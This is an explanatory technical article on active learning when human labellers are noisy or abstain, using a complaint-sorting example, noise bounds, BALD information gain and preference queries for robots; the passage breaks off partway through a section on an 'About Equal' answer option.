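# Active learning with imperfect human labellers and the cost of uninformative queries

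## How active learning works and what it assumes about the person answering

Active learning is a branch of machine learning in which the model being trained selects the examples that people label. A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, ordinarily learns from a large set of items that somebody has already sorted. Sorting items usually costs more than collecting them, so researchers look for ways to train an equally good classifier with fewer labels. The technical literature calls whoever supplies the labels the oracle. That term implies that the labels are always right, but human labellers make mistakes, which cause much of the difficulty in the subject.

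A hypothetical consumer agency has 50,000 written complaints to sort into six classes: billing, delivery, faulty goods, cancellations, fraud and privacy. It can pay for 1,000 answers. The complaints are the pool, the 1,000 answers are the budget, and each request for an answer about one complaint is a query. The agency could choose the 1,000 complaints by random sampling, which gives every complaint the same chance of being picked. A more complicated method is worth using only if it does better than random sampling.

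An active learner spends the budget in small steps. Labellers first sort a few dozen complaints, and the software trains a rough classifier on them. The classifier then estimates the probability of each of the six classes for every complaint left in the pool. A formula turns those six probabilities into one number, the acquisition score, and the complaint with the highest score goes to a labeller. The software adds the answer to the training set and retrains the classifier. This changes the probabilities, so the software rescores the whole pool and repeats the cycle until the money runs out. This pool-based method is the most common in practice, according to *Active learning*, an overview from the engineering association IEEE.

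Retraining after every answer is slow and keeps labellers waiting, so most teams would send out queries in batches of, say, 50. The queries in a batch need to differ from one another as well as score highly, or the agency may pay to have nearly the same complaint read 50 times.

### Measuring the model's doubt

The default acquisition score is the model's uncertainty about its prediction. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, named this approach uncertainty sampling. They had only two classes, so they could query the items whose estimated probability was closest to 0.5. With six classes, uncertainty can be defined in more than one way, and the University of Maryland's lecture slides *Active Learning* (2014) give the usual three definitions. Below, p₁ is the probability of the most likely class and p₂ is the probability of the second most likely.

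- Least confidence queries the item with the largest 1 − p₁.
- Margin queries the item with the smallest p₁ − p₂.
- Entropy queries the item with the largest −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, a sum over all the classes. With six classes it runs from 0 bits, when the model is certain, to about 2.58 bits, when every class is equally likely.

The three can disagree, as a small calculation with three complaints shows.

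| Complaint | Class probabilities | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.46, 0.44, then 0.025 four times | 0.54 | 0.02 | 1.57 |
| B | 0.40, then 0.12 five times | 0.60 | 0.28 | 2.36 |
| C | 0.34, 0.30, 0.30, then 0.02 three times | 0.66 | 0.04 | 1.91 |

Least confidence selects complaint C for labelling, margin selects A, and entropy selects B. Complaint A might concern a charge for a parcel that never came, which could go under billing or delivery. Complaint B might be an ordinary fraud report that uses words the classifier has not seen before. A person would hesitate over A and classify B immediately, but the probabilities don't show this difference. Another method, query by committee, trains several models and picks the items on which they disagree most. Some methods estimate information gain, which is how much one answer is expected to reduce uncertainty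 about the model's parameters.

Lewis and Gale's experiment shows why people took to the idea. They had 319,463 headlines from the AP newswire and ten rare topics, each covering at most 0.5% of the headlines. Each run started with three headlines on the topic and added four more per round for 249 rounds, for a total of 999 labels. For most topics, random sampling needed 100,000 labels or more to do as well, and in some cases the ratio of labels needed reached 500.

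That ratio needs some discounting. A random 500 headlines will usually contain no example of a topic that turns up once in a thousand, so random sampling was at a disadvantage that it would not have with six classes of roughly similar size. On six of the ten topics, the 999 chosen headlines also produced a better classifier than the entire training set did, which Lewis and Gale read as a sign that their training method made poor use of large sets. No person answered the queries, because the program looked up each label in a keyword field that the news agency had filled in long before.

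### Four assumptions about the labeller

Donmez and Carbonell (2008), in *Proactive learning*, name four assumptions that experiments of this kind make about the labeller, or oracle: it is infallible (never wrong), indefatigable (always answers), individual (there is only one) and insensitive to costs (free, or always the same price). All four fail when the labellers are people. The paper's remedy, proactive learning, chooses the labeller and the item together under a fixed budget.

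The first assumption to fail is that every query costs the same, because a four-page complaint takes longer to read than a two-line one. Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models*, reviewed about 60 methods designed for more realistic labellers. In some of these methods, the cost of a query depends on the number of words in a document or the length of a voice mail in seconds. In others, it depends on both the item and the labeller, since labellers differ in hourly wage and reading speed. If the agency pays a flat fee per answer, its own costs are simpler to account for, but labellers earn less per hour on long complaints and so have a reason to rush or skip them.

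Most labelling campaigns employ several labellers, not the single one that active learning assumes, and their answers differ. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), three doctoral students, did the labelling themselves. They applied the same written instructions to 100 texts from each of 14 political-science studies, without conferring, and every question had a yes-or-no answer. Pairs of labellers agreed on average on 98.7% of the texts for negative campaigning, but on only 53.3% for emotive rhetoric, which is about what tossing coins would give. They skipped the training and trial rounds that a professional team would have had, so the low figures probably overstate the problem. Still, a method that expects one true label per query cannot represent a task like identifying emotive rhetoric.

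The assumption that labellers are always right can fail in several ways, and for an active learner the distribution of errors can matter more than their number. Herde and colleagues list causes of error that researchers have identified, including missing knowledge, hard items, boredom, low pay and lapses of concentration. In one crowdsourcing study they cite, raising the fee from 10 to 25 cents per query improved the answers. They also warn that unskilled labellers tend not to notice their own mistakes, which limits what the agency can learn by asking people how confident they are. Wrong labels among those returned are called label noise, which takes several forms.

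The mildest type of labelling error is equally likely on every query. In an example from Herde and colleagues, a labeller has a 90% probability of reading a handwritten digit correctly, whichever digit it is and however well it is written. If labellers make such errors independently, collecting more answers to the same query tends to average them out. Error rates that depend on the true class are slightly worse, as when a labeller recognises 90% of the 1s but only 70% of the 7s.

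Errors that become more common near the class boundary cause more trouble. The boundary is where the best possible classifier would switch from one class to another, and items close to it resemble both. In the digit example, a 7 written so carelessly that it could pass for a 2 lies near the boundary. Uncertainty sampling selects items near the boundary, so it collects these errors at a higher rate than random sampling does. Suppose that the agency's labellers misfile 5% of plain complaints and 35% of borderline ones, and that one complaint in ten is borderline. A random sample of a thousand complaints would then have about 80 wrong labels. If uncertainty sampling fills 80% of its thousand with borderline complaints, the same labellers, working with the same care, would get about 290 wrong.

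Systematic errors are those that most labellers share. In Lewis and Gale's headline data, for example, the "bonds" topic included any headline whose keyword contained the letters "bond", so the obituary of an ornithologist called James Bond counted as a story about bonds. Anyone who applied the same rule would have repeated the mistake. People also make the same mistakes as each other when an instruction misleads them or they share a misconception, and a second or third opinion then only confirms the wrong label. Uncertainty sampling gives little protection, because a classifier that has learned a consistent mistake will be confident about it, and the method will stop querying examples of it. Error rates of every kind can also change during a labelling campaign, falling with practice and rising again with exhaustion or boredom.

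The remaining assumption is that labellers always answer. An abstention is when a labeller says "I don't know" or doesn't respond, instead of giving a label. The response probability is the chance that a given query returns a label. (The literature also uses "abstention" for a finished classifier declining to classify an item, which is a different subject.) Some labellers abstain because they cannot answer, and others because they are unwilling to.

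*Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes a labeller who cannot answer some queries at first. She is sorting web pages by whether they are about basketball, and gets stuck on a page about basketball jerseys. She is willing and attentive, but has not yet decided what her category covers. After several similar pages, she may suddenly decide how to label all sports clothing, and from then on she answers without trouble. In the paper's mathematical model, each new query from the unclear region has a fixed probability β of triggering this "epiphany", so the learner receives about 1/β abstentions first, or around twenty if β is 5%. Experience does not help when the item itself lacks the necessary information, as when half of a complaint is missing.

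A labeller who will not answer is able to, but is busy or tired, or gains by skipping. *Bayesian Active Learning With Abstention Feedbacks* (2019) gives the example of crowd workers who are paid per label and so skip the hard items near the boundary. The agency sees the same empty field whether a labeller cannot answer or will not, but the remedies differ. Clearer instructions or a better-informed labeller can help when people cannot answer, and different pay or shorter shifts when they will not. The agency also cannot tell the cause from which items are skipped. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (2016) also analyses labellers who abstain more often closer to the boundary, and either uncertainty or a wish to earn more per hour would produce that pattern.

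### Where models and people hesitate together

Boundary errors and boundary abstentions both come from the central difficulty of active learning with human labellers, which is that the items a model is unsure about are often the ones people are unsure about too. If the overlap were complete, uncertainty sampling would select the questions that labellers answer worst. Measuring the actual overlap requires data with many human votes per item.

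In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) ran eight image classifiers on two such collections. CIFAR-10H holds 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles, each labelled by about 50 people, and FER+ holds photographs of faces that up to ten people sorted by emotion. The classifiers gave conflicting answers on 1,646 of the CIFAR-10H photographs. People had disagreed on 1,391 of those, or 85%, compared with 64% of all the photographs, though a single dissenter among the 50 was enough to count as disagreement. For the faces, the corresponding figures were 88% and 72%. A query chosen because models disagree was thus only somewhat more likely than a random one to land on an item that divides people.

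Singh and Pakrashi draw nearly the opposite lesson, that model uncertainty is a poor guide to human ambiguity. The correlation between a classifier's uncertainty and human disagreement was only 0.24 to 0.55, and people disagreed about 5,044 CIFAR-10H photographs on which all eight classifiers agreed. Both readings fit the numbers. Those photographs matter a great deal to anyone who uses a model's confidence to flag doubtful items for review, but less to someone choosing queries, who pays mainly for labels on items about which the model is uncertain.

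For text, which is closer to the agency's problem, the overlap looks stronger. Nakamura and colleagues also gave their political-science texts to 13 language models and measured how much the models disagreed, on a scale from 0 to 0.5. In the seven tasks where the students agreed most, the models' disagreement averaged 0.075 on texts where all three students agreed and 0.250 on texts where they did not. A group of 165 crowd workers also disagreed more on the texts that had divided the students. Some of the students' disagreement came from the instructions. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for one task, with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, agreement among the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The agency could revise its own instructions in this way before spending most of its budget.

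A broader study, however, *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025), covered 29 models and 11 indicators of difficulty. It found that human and model assessments of difficulty do not always match, and that the model-based estimates common in active learning do not correspond to disagreement between labellers.

The overlap is probably real but partial, and it may well depend on how far training has progressed. Singh and Pakrashi's classifiers had learned from tens of thousands of labelled images, which had already removed much of the doubt that more examples could settle. A classifier that has seen only 60 complaints is unsure about nearly everything, including many complaints that any clerk could file easily. The early queries of a campaign are therefore likely to be mostly easy for people, and the later ones harder. Singh and Pakrashi leave tracking model disagreement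 during training to future work.

The same problem arises in the supervision of AI systems, where careful human judgement is often the scarcest input. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual procedure. People see two answers from a language model and say which is better, developers train a reward model on those choices, and the reward model's scores guide the language model's further training. Developers often use active learning to collect these judgements, which are noisy and subjective and vary from person to person. In the standard statistical model of such comparisons, the probability that a person prefers one answer depends only on the difference in quality between the two, and it is one half when they are equally good. The pair that a reward model ranks with the least confidence may therefore be one on which a person's choice is close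 to random, and that choice is expensive to collect if the judge is a doctor or an experienced programmer.

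## Estimating what selection can save when answers are noisy

Before paying for active learning, the agency needs a rough idea of how many answers it would save. The easiest case to calculate has only one unknown number. Suppose the agency also has to mark complaints as urgent or not urgent, and urgency depends only on how much money the customer lost. The agency ranks the 50,000 complaints by loss and gives each a position from 0 (the smallest loss) to 1 (the largest). Complaints positioned above an unknown threshold are urgent. If the agency estimated the threshold to within 1/1000, it would misfile at most about 50 complaints.

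Bisection sends the first query to the complaint at position 0.5. If the labeller answers "urgent", the threshold is lower down and the next query goes to 0.25. Otherwise it goes to 0.75. Each answer halves the interval that contains the threshold, so ten perfect answers narrow it to 1/1024. Random sampling relies on complaints happening to fall close to the threshold, and it needs about 1,500 answers to come within 1/1000 with 95% confidence. For a target ten times stricter, bisection needs three or four more answers and random sampling needs ten times as many. Zhu's dissertation, *Interactive Machine Learning* (2023, revised December 2025), gives the general form. For an error of ε, bisection needs about log(1/ε) labels and random sampling about 1/ε, which is an exponential saving.

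Even with perfect answers, the saving depends on the shape of the class. If the urgent complaints filled a band in the middle of the ranking that covered only 1% of it, nearly every answer would be "not urgent" and wouldn't show which way to move. Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of convergence in active learning*, describes this difference with the disagreement coefficient, which measures how quickly the share of disputed items grows as classifiers move away from the best one. The coefficient is 2 for a threshold and 100 for the 1% band, and a high value means that active learning helps less.

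### A constant error rate

Now suppose that labellers are wrong 25% of the time, regardless of where the complaint ranks. Plain bisection never returns to a half it has discarded, so it needs ten correct answers in a row, and the chance of that is under 6%.

The simplest way to handle noisy answers is to put each query to several labellers and take the majority answer. If n labellers err independently with probability p, the majority is wrong with probability at most exp(−2n(1/2 − p)²). For 95% confidence over ten steps, the agency can allow each step a 0.5% chance of failure. With p = 0.25, the bound requires 43 answers a step, or about 430 in all. This is conservative, since an exact calculation gives 23 a step. Solving the bound for n gives n = 2 ln(200)/(1 − 2p)², so the number of answers it requires is proportional to 1/(1 − 2p)², which is 4 at a 25% error rate and 100 at 45%.

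*Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* notes that some methods need fewer queries than repeating each one until the answer is clear. Castro and Nowak, in *Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning*, describe one that starts by treating every position as equally likely to be the threshold and never rules any out. If a labeller who is right 75% of the time says that the complaint at 0.5 is urgent, the method puts 75% of the probability below 0.5 and 25% above. The next query goes to the median of the new distribution, which is 1/3 (it would be 1/4 if the labeller were always right). A wrong answer moves probability the wrong way, and later answers move it back.

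Burnashev and Zigangirov studied a version of this method that places its queries on a grid. They proved that after n answers with error rate p, the chance of ending in the wrong interval of width t is at most (1/t)(1/2 + √(p(1 − p)))ⁿ. At a 25% error rate, 143 answers are therefore enough to find the correct interval of width 1/1000 with 95% confidence, a third of the number required by the bound for majority voting.

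| Labellers' error rate | 1/(1 − 2p)² | Answers with majority voting | Answers with noisy bisection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 | 140 | 30 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 170 | 45 |
| 25% | 4 | 430 | 143 |
| 40% | 25 | 2,650 | 976 |
| 45% | 100 | 10,600 | 3,947 |

The same noise affects random sampling, so it would need more than its original 1,500 answers. Noise at a constant rate makes each answer less informative, but the error of noisy bisection still falls exponentially with the number of answers, n, while the error of random sampling falls only as 1/n. All of this assumes that errors are independent, since extra answers do not correct a mistake that the labellers share.

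### Errors that concentrate at the boundary

Human errors are more likely to cluster near the boundary, here the threshold. Bisection makes most of its queries in that region, and as the error rate p there approaches 50%, the factor 1/(1 − 2p)² grows without limit.

The Tsybakov noise condition limits how quickly labellers' accuracy falls to chance as queries approach the decision boundary. In the version for a threshold in Castro and Nowak's *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, a labeller answers a query near the threshold correctly with probability at least 1/2 + c·x^(κ−1), where x is the query's distance from the threshold. If κ = 1, labellers keep a fixed advantage over chance all the way to the threshold, as in the table. If κ = 2, the advantage shrinks in proportion to the distance. Higher values describe labellers who are close to chance over a wide range around the threshold. Castro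 and Nowak consider κ = 2 the most likely in practice, because small errors in the measured features turn a sharp jump into a slope.

For κ = 2, suppose a labeller is right with probability 1/2 + x about a point at distance x from the threshold. A trustworthy majority then takes 265 answers at a distance of 0.1 and about 26,500 at 0.01. Because getting ten times closer takes a hundred times as many answers, bisection uses nearly all of its answers on the last few steps, and the distance shrinks only as 1/√n, where n is the total number of answers.

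Mistakes close to the threshold, however, add little to the excess error, which is the error beyond that of the best possible classifier. Misfiling a complaint on which labellers split 51 to 49 adds only two percentage points to the chance of being wrong about it. With κ = 2, both the number of misfiled complaints and the average error each adds are proportional to the distance x, so the excess error is proportional to x² and falls as 1/n. Under random sampling, the fraction of queries that land within x of the threshold is proportional to x, so the distance shrinks only as n^(−1/3) and the excess error as n^(−2/3).

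For any κ above 1, Castro and Nowak proved that the excess error can fall no faster than n^(−κ/(2κ−2)) with active learning and n^(−κ/(2κ−1)) with random sampling. They also gave an active method that comes within a logarithmic factor of the active learning limit. The saving is now polynomial rather than exponential, so a stricter target multiplies the number of answers needed instead of adding a few. The next table shows how many answers are needed at these rates to make the excess error ten times smaller.

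| κ | Active learning | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a fixed number of extra answers | 10 times as many |
| 1.5 | 5 times as many | 22 times as many |
| 2 | 10 times as many | 32 times as many |
| 3 | 22 times as many | 46 times as many |
| 5 | 40 times as many | 63 times as many |
| very large | 100 times as many | 100 times as many |

A real complaint has many features rather than a single position in a ranking. Castro and Nowak cover this case by adding to both denominators a number ρ, which grows with the number of features and falls as the boundary gets smoother. With κ = 2 and ρ = 4, reducing the excess error tenfold takes about 1,000 times as many answers with active learning and 3,200 times as many with random sampling. The ratio between the two is the same as before, but both methods now need so many answers that 1,000 may not be enough to reach the error targets at which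 the ratio is large.

Castro and Nowak's method requires κ, which the agency will not know in advance. Hanneke showed that the agency can do without κ by using an older algorithm, A². This algorithm keeps every classifier that the answers so far have not ruled out and queries only items on which those classifiers disagree. It beats the known rates for random sampling under Tsybakov noise, provided that the disagreement coefficient is finite.

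The savings depend on exactly how the noise condition is stated. *Nuances in Margin Conditions Determine Gains in Active Learning* (2021) proves that under another common form of the condition, with items spread fairly evenly, no active learner improves on the rate of random sampling by more than a constant factor. Gains return when the items are unevenly spread, because an active learner can cover the whole boundary, while a random sample might miss parts of it. I would therefore treat the table as a best case for well-behaved noise rather than a forecast.

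### The cost that no selection rule removes

So far we have assumed that the noise follows a known pattern and that some available classifier matches the true boundary. Without those assumptions, even the best classifier the agency could train has some error rate η, because the labels are noisy, the model is too simple, or both. The agency wants a classifier with an error rate within ε of η.

Kääriäinen (2006), in *Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case*, proved that for some data any active learner needs on the order of (η/ε)² queries to do this. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, raised the bound to d(η/ε)², where d is the VC dimension, a measure of the classifier's flexibility. (It is the largest number of items that the classifier could sort into two classes in every possible way.)

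The data in their proof consist of one very common type of item with an obvious label and d − 1 rarer types on which labellers are almost evenly split. Learning about one rare type does not help with another. With η = 10% and ε = 1%, the rare types together make up 24% of the pool, and labellers split 58 to 42 on each. Identifying the majority label takes on the order of 144 answers per type, however the learner chooses its queries, because each answer carries so little information.

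Selection still helps in this example because the learner can stop asking about the obvious items. Random sampling would use 76% of its queries on them, so active learning needs roughly a quarter as many answers. In general, the corresponding bound for random sampling is dη/ε², which is larger than the bound for active learning by a factor of 1/η. For years, researchers could prove a reduction of this size only for restricted kinds of classifier. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) proved it for every class of classifiers, with an algorithm that, to leading order, needs fewer labels than random sampling by a factor proportional to η. Active learning therefore always has some advantage in theory, but with noisy labels it may be only a small multiple.

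The agency can get a rough value for η before committing itself by having two labellers independently sort the same 200 randomly chosen complaints and counting how often they disagree. If their answers are like independent draws from the same workforce, the error from labelling noise is between half the disagreement rate and the full rate. Disagreement on 20% of complaints would put η at 10% to 20%, or higher if the model is too simple for the task. In data like those in the proof, items whose labels are close to coin flips make up about 2η of the pool, so the agency could hope to cut the number of labels it needs by a factor of 2.5 to 5, or by more if its data are more favourable.

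An agency also has to decide how close to the best classifier it needs to get. With η at 10%, the term (η/ε)² is 4 for a classifier within five percentage points of the best, 100 within one point, and 400 within half a point. Only the ratios between these numbers are useful, because the constants in the proofs are loose. Going from five points to one would require about 25 times as many answers in the worst case, so an agency with a fixed budget may do better to accept five points, or to spend money on clearer instructions that lower η.

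Beygelzimer and colleagues tested their method on five standard datasets. It requested between 40% and 82% of the available labels, and its error rates ranged from 3.1 points lower to 0.8 points higher than those from training on all the labels. It requested 68% and 82% of the labels on the two datasets with the highest error rates, at 23% to 29%. It still requested 75% on a cleaner dataset with an error rate of about 13%, so noise does not fully explain the number of requests. As in most such experiments, the labels had already been collected.

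### Letting the classifier decline

The lower bounds all come from items that are nearly coin flips, where a learner needs many answers to find out which label is slightly more likely. Zhu and Nowak (2022), in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention*, avoid needing so many answers by letting the finished classifier decline to answer, which is different from letting labellers abstain. Their scoring rule counts each refusal as 1/2 − γ of a mistake, slightly less than the half a mistake that a random guess makes on average. With γ = 0.1, a refusal counts as 0.4 of a mistake, and declining is the best choice whenever the probability of "urgent" is between 40% and 60%.

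The algorithm keeps all the probability models that fit the answers so far reasonably well. For each new complaint, it takes the lowest and highest probability of "urgent" that any of these models gives. There are three possible outcomes:

- The whole range lies between 1/2 − γ and 1/2 + γ. The classifier declines, and the algorithm buys no label.
- The whole range lies on one side of 1/2. The better answer is already clear, so again there is no query.
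- In every other case, the algorithm sends the complaint to a labeller.

The learner can therefore query only while the range is wider than γ. Zhu's dissertation explains the saving with a pool of one item. About 1/γ² answers, up to logarithmic factors, narrow the range to γ/2. A range that narrow either fits inside the zone where the classifier may decline or excludes 1/2. The learner never has to tell 50.1% from 49.9%, so a stricter target requires no more answers. For a full pool, the number of labels is proportional to the complexity of the model, to 1/γ² and to a power of log(1/ε), which is what "polylogarithmic" refers to. This result holds without any condition on the noise. Zhu and Nowak credit Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy with the first such result, in 2021, but that method had no efficient implementation.

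The same rule prevents a failure that Zhu and Nowak call noise-seeking. Suppose a large group of complaints splits labellers exactly in half. Either label is equally good for these complaints, but a learner that queries every item whose better label is still in doubt will keep asking about them indefinitely. Zhu and Nowak's algorithm stops asking about an item once it has established that labellers split almost evenly on it. They prove that for any sufficiently large budget B, there is a problem on which every learner of the first kind keeps an excess error on the order of 1/B, while their algorithm reaches the target.

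This result depends on a lenient comparison between a classifier that may abstain and the best classifier that must always answer. To match the best classifier that may also abstain, the learner again needs on the order of 1/ε² labels, because it must locate the edge of the abstention zone as precisely as it previously had to locate 1/2. If the agency insists on an answer for every complaint, the method matches the best possible rates under well-behaved noise, but the exponential saving is not available in general.

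The choice of γ also matters. Zhu and Nowak suggest 0.01 as an example, which makes 1/γ² equal to 10,000, ten times the agency's budget even before accounting for the model's complexity. A γ of 0.1 reduces the factor to 100 but widens the range of complaints the classifier may refuse. The main theorem also assumes that one of the candidate models gives the true probabilities, although an extension relaxes this. The dissertation's chapter on the method has proofs but no experiments, so the method's saving on real data is unknown.

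Someone also has to handle the items the classifier declines. If it declined a tenth of the 50,000 complaints, staff would have to sort 5,000 by hand, five times as many as the agency had planned to label.

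## Telling an informative query from a trivial or an ambiguous one

Complaint A in the first section was hard for both people and the classifier, while complaint B was hard only for the classifier. A group of classifiers can show this difference, which one classifier's probabilities could not.

Suppose the agency trains a hundred classifiers that all fit the answers so far. If they all give A a 46% chance of being about billing and a 44% chance of being about delivery, their predictions are the same, so a label for A would not favour any classifier over the others. For B, 40 of the classifiers might predict fraud with certainty, while a different 12 predict each of the other five classes with certainty. The average probabilities for B are the same as before, but one reliable answer would rule out at least 60 of the hundred.

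### Information gain in two terms

Information gain measures this difference. It equals H(θ) − H(θ | y), where θ is the model's parameters, y is the answer to a query and H is entropy. H(θ) is the uncertainty about the parameters before the query, and H(θ | y) is the uncertainty after it, averaged over the possible answers. Calculating the gain in this form would mean retraining the classifier for every possible answer to every candidate, or 300,000 times per query for 50,000 complaints and six classes.

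Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoided the retraining by rearranging the formula. The combined doubt about θ and y is the same in whichever order one adds it up:

H(θ) + H(y | θ) = H(y) + H(θ | y)

Moving one term across from each side gives

information gain = H(θ) − H(θ | y) = H(y) − H(y | θ)

The last expression involves only entropies of the answer, which has six possible values. Its first term, H(y), is the predictive entropy, which is the entropy of the average prediction across all the plausible models. The second term, the expected entropy, is the average of the entropies of the models' individual predictions.

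Predictive entropy measures all the uncertainty about the answer, while expected entropy measures only answer uncertainty, which would remain even if we knew the correct parameters, because the item is ambiguous or the labeller erratic. Subtracting expected entropy from predictive entropy gives the query's gain, which measures model uncertainty, the part that more data would remove. Complaint A's predictive and expected entropies are both 1.57 bits, so its gain is zero. Each classifier is certain about complaint B, but they disagree, so its expected entropy is zero and its gain is the full 2.36 bits of predictive entropy.

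Houlsby and colleagues called the method Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD. It favours items on which the plausible models disagree even though each is confident. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019), a paper on classifying the shapes of galaxies, calls this "confident disagreement".

The agency's other task, marking complaints as urgent or not urgent, gives simpler numbers. The table shows three complaints, then repeats the third with a labeller who is wrong 25% of the time.

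| Complaint | Probability of "urgent" in the plausible models | Predictive entropy (bits) | Expected entropy (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0.99 in all | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Ambiguous | 0.5 in all | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Contested | 0.95 in half, 0.05 in half | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Contested, with 25% of answers flipped | 0.725 in half, 0.275 in half | 1 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

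The trivial and ambiguous complaints are equally useless to label. Everyone already knows the answer to the trivial one, and the ambiguous one is equally likely to get either label whichever model is right. Entropy sampling avoids the trivial complaint but ranks the ambiguous and contested ones equally, at 1 bit each. Least confidence and margin sampling have the same fault because they use the same averaged probabilities.

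The flipped answers bring the two groups of models' predictions closer together. A model that gives "urgent" a 0.95 chance now predicts that answer with probability 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.725. Each answer provides 0.15 bits of information instead of 0.71, so the agency would need at least five of them to learn as much as it would from one answer by a careful labeller.

Houlsby and colleagues point out that letting a committee of models vote does not solve the problem, because votes discard the models' confidence. If half the committee gives the ambiguous complaint a probability of 0.49 and the other half gives it 0.51, the vote splits evenly, just as it does for the contested complaint.

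To test BALD, Houlsby and colleagues built an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points on the class boundary. Entropy sampling and committee votes performed poorly there, while BALD avoided the block. On many real datasets, though, entropy sampling did as well as BALD, which they attribute to low noise in those datasets. BALD is therefore worth the extra computation mainly when much of the pool is ambiguous. It also did badly on the first few queries in some runs, when the model had little data, so Houlsby and colleagues suggest picking those items at random.

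With large neural networks, practitioners can't list all the plausible models, so they approximate them. One common method, Monte Carlo dropout, switches off random parts of a single network and treats each result as a separate model. *BALD-SAM* (2026) applies BALD to interactive segmentation, in which a person's prompts help software outline objects in images. It calls BALD's two terms total uncertainty and data ambiguity. Either term can be badly wrong if the approximate models are too similar, since they will then agree even where they have learned little.

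BALD also measures information about the model's parameters, which is not always what the user wants. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) points out that BALD ignores which items the model will later have to classify. If the agency's pool included complaints about a product it no longer regulates, labels for them could teach the classifier a lot about that product's vocabulary without helping it classify new complaints.

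### Comparisons that people cannot answer

In the complaints example, the learner chooses from existing items. Some systems construct their own queries, and a poor acquisition score can lead them to construct questions that nobody can answer. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) found this problem in a popular method for teaching robots what people want.

A person watches a robot make two or more movements, called trajectories, and picks the one they prefer. The software models the person's preferences with a reward R(ξ) = ω·Φ(ξ) for each trajectory ξ, where Φ lists features such as speed and distance from obstacles, and ω holds the weight the person gives each feature. The aim is to learn ω from as few choices as possible. In the standard choice model, the probability of choosing a trajectory is proportional to exp(R), so the person usually chooses the better one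 but makes more mistakes when the rewards are close.

The popular method, volume removal, selects the query Q that maximises

E_q E_ω [1 − P(q | Q, ω)]

where q is the person's answer. Each answer multiplies the weight of every candidate ω by the probability P(q | Q, ω) that a person with that ω would have given it. The objective is the share of the total weight that the answer removes on average, and removing as much as possible sounds like a good way to narrow down the candidates.

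Bıyık and colleagues proved that a query with identical options is a global optimum of this objective. The objective equals 1 minus the sum of the squares of p̄(q), where p̄(q) is the probability of answer q averaged over all the candidate ω. With K options, these probabilities add up to 1, so their squares add up to at least 1/K, and the objective cannot exceed 1 − 1/K. If all K options are the same trajectory, each has a probability of exactly 1/K whatever the person wants, so the query reaches the maximum even though its answer carries no information.

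For two options, volume removal and predictive entropy both increase as p̄ approaches one half, so they rank queries in the same order. Volume removal is therefore equivalent to entropy sampling here, and it cannot distinguish an ambiguous comparison from a contested one. Bıyık and colleagues argue that it worked well in earlier research because the search for the best query usually got stuck at a local optimum before it reached the global optimum, which is a useless query.

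Nearly identical options cause the same problem. In the paper's example, a household robot could reach for a plate at any speed from 0 to 10 m/s, and the software has no initial information about which speed the person prefers. Volume removal asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 m/s, because a perfect answer would eliminate half of the possible speeds, but people can't see the difference between the two.

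Suppose the reward drops by 1 for every metre per second away from the person's preferred speed. Someone who likes slow movements would then choose 4.9 m/s over 5.1 m/s only 55% of the time, and the information gain is about 0.007 bits. A choice between 2.5 and 7.5 m/s gains about 0.74 bits, a hundred times as much, because most people would have a clear preference. Volume removal gives the two questions the same score because each answer has an average probability of one half in both.

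Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with information gain, H(q | Q) − E_ω H(q | ω, Q). The first term is the software's uncertainty about what the person will answer, and the second is the person's own uncertainty when answering. A query with identical options now scores zero, the lowest possible gain, and one with nearly identical options scores close to zero. The formula needs no separate term for how easy a query is to answer, because a random answer gives the software no information. Information gain takes about as long to calculate as volume removal.

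They compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks, including driving a car, tossing an object into baskets and reaching past obstacles with an arm. For each task they simulated 100 people with random weights, who answered according to the choice model the software assumed. Information gain learned the weights faster in all four tasks. It also led to far fewer wrong answers than volume removal, especially in the early queries, and slightly fewer than random queries.

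Real people then answered 30 questions in each task, 15 from each method in random order, without knowing which method produced which question. Fifteen people took part in the driving and tossing simulations, and twelve watched a real one-armed robot on wheels, the Fetch. After each question, they rated how easy it was to choose on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the options apart.

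Participants rated the information gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal produced several pairs that they could not tell apart, while information gain avoided this problem. The difference was statistically significant for driving and tossing. At the end of those two tasks, each participant saw one trajectory optimised for each method's learned weights, and on average they preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05). Bıyık and colleagues left the Fetch robot out of this test because optimising its movements would have taken too long.

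The user study is better evidence that information gain produces easier questions than that it reduces the number of questions needed. It compared information gain only with volume removal, which has a known defect, and not with random questions. Participants also ranked the features by importance beforehand, to encourage consistency, so their answers were probably more consistent than most people's would be.

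### Letting people answer "About Equal"

Bıyık and colleagues also tried giving people a third answer, "About Equal". Their model of this answer adds a threshold δ, the smallest difference in reward that a person can perceive. The probability of choosing trajectory 1 over trajectory 2 becomes

P(1) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(2) − R(1)))

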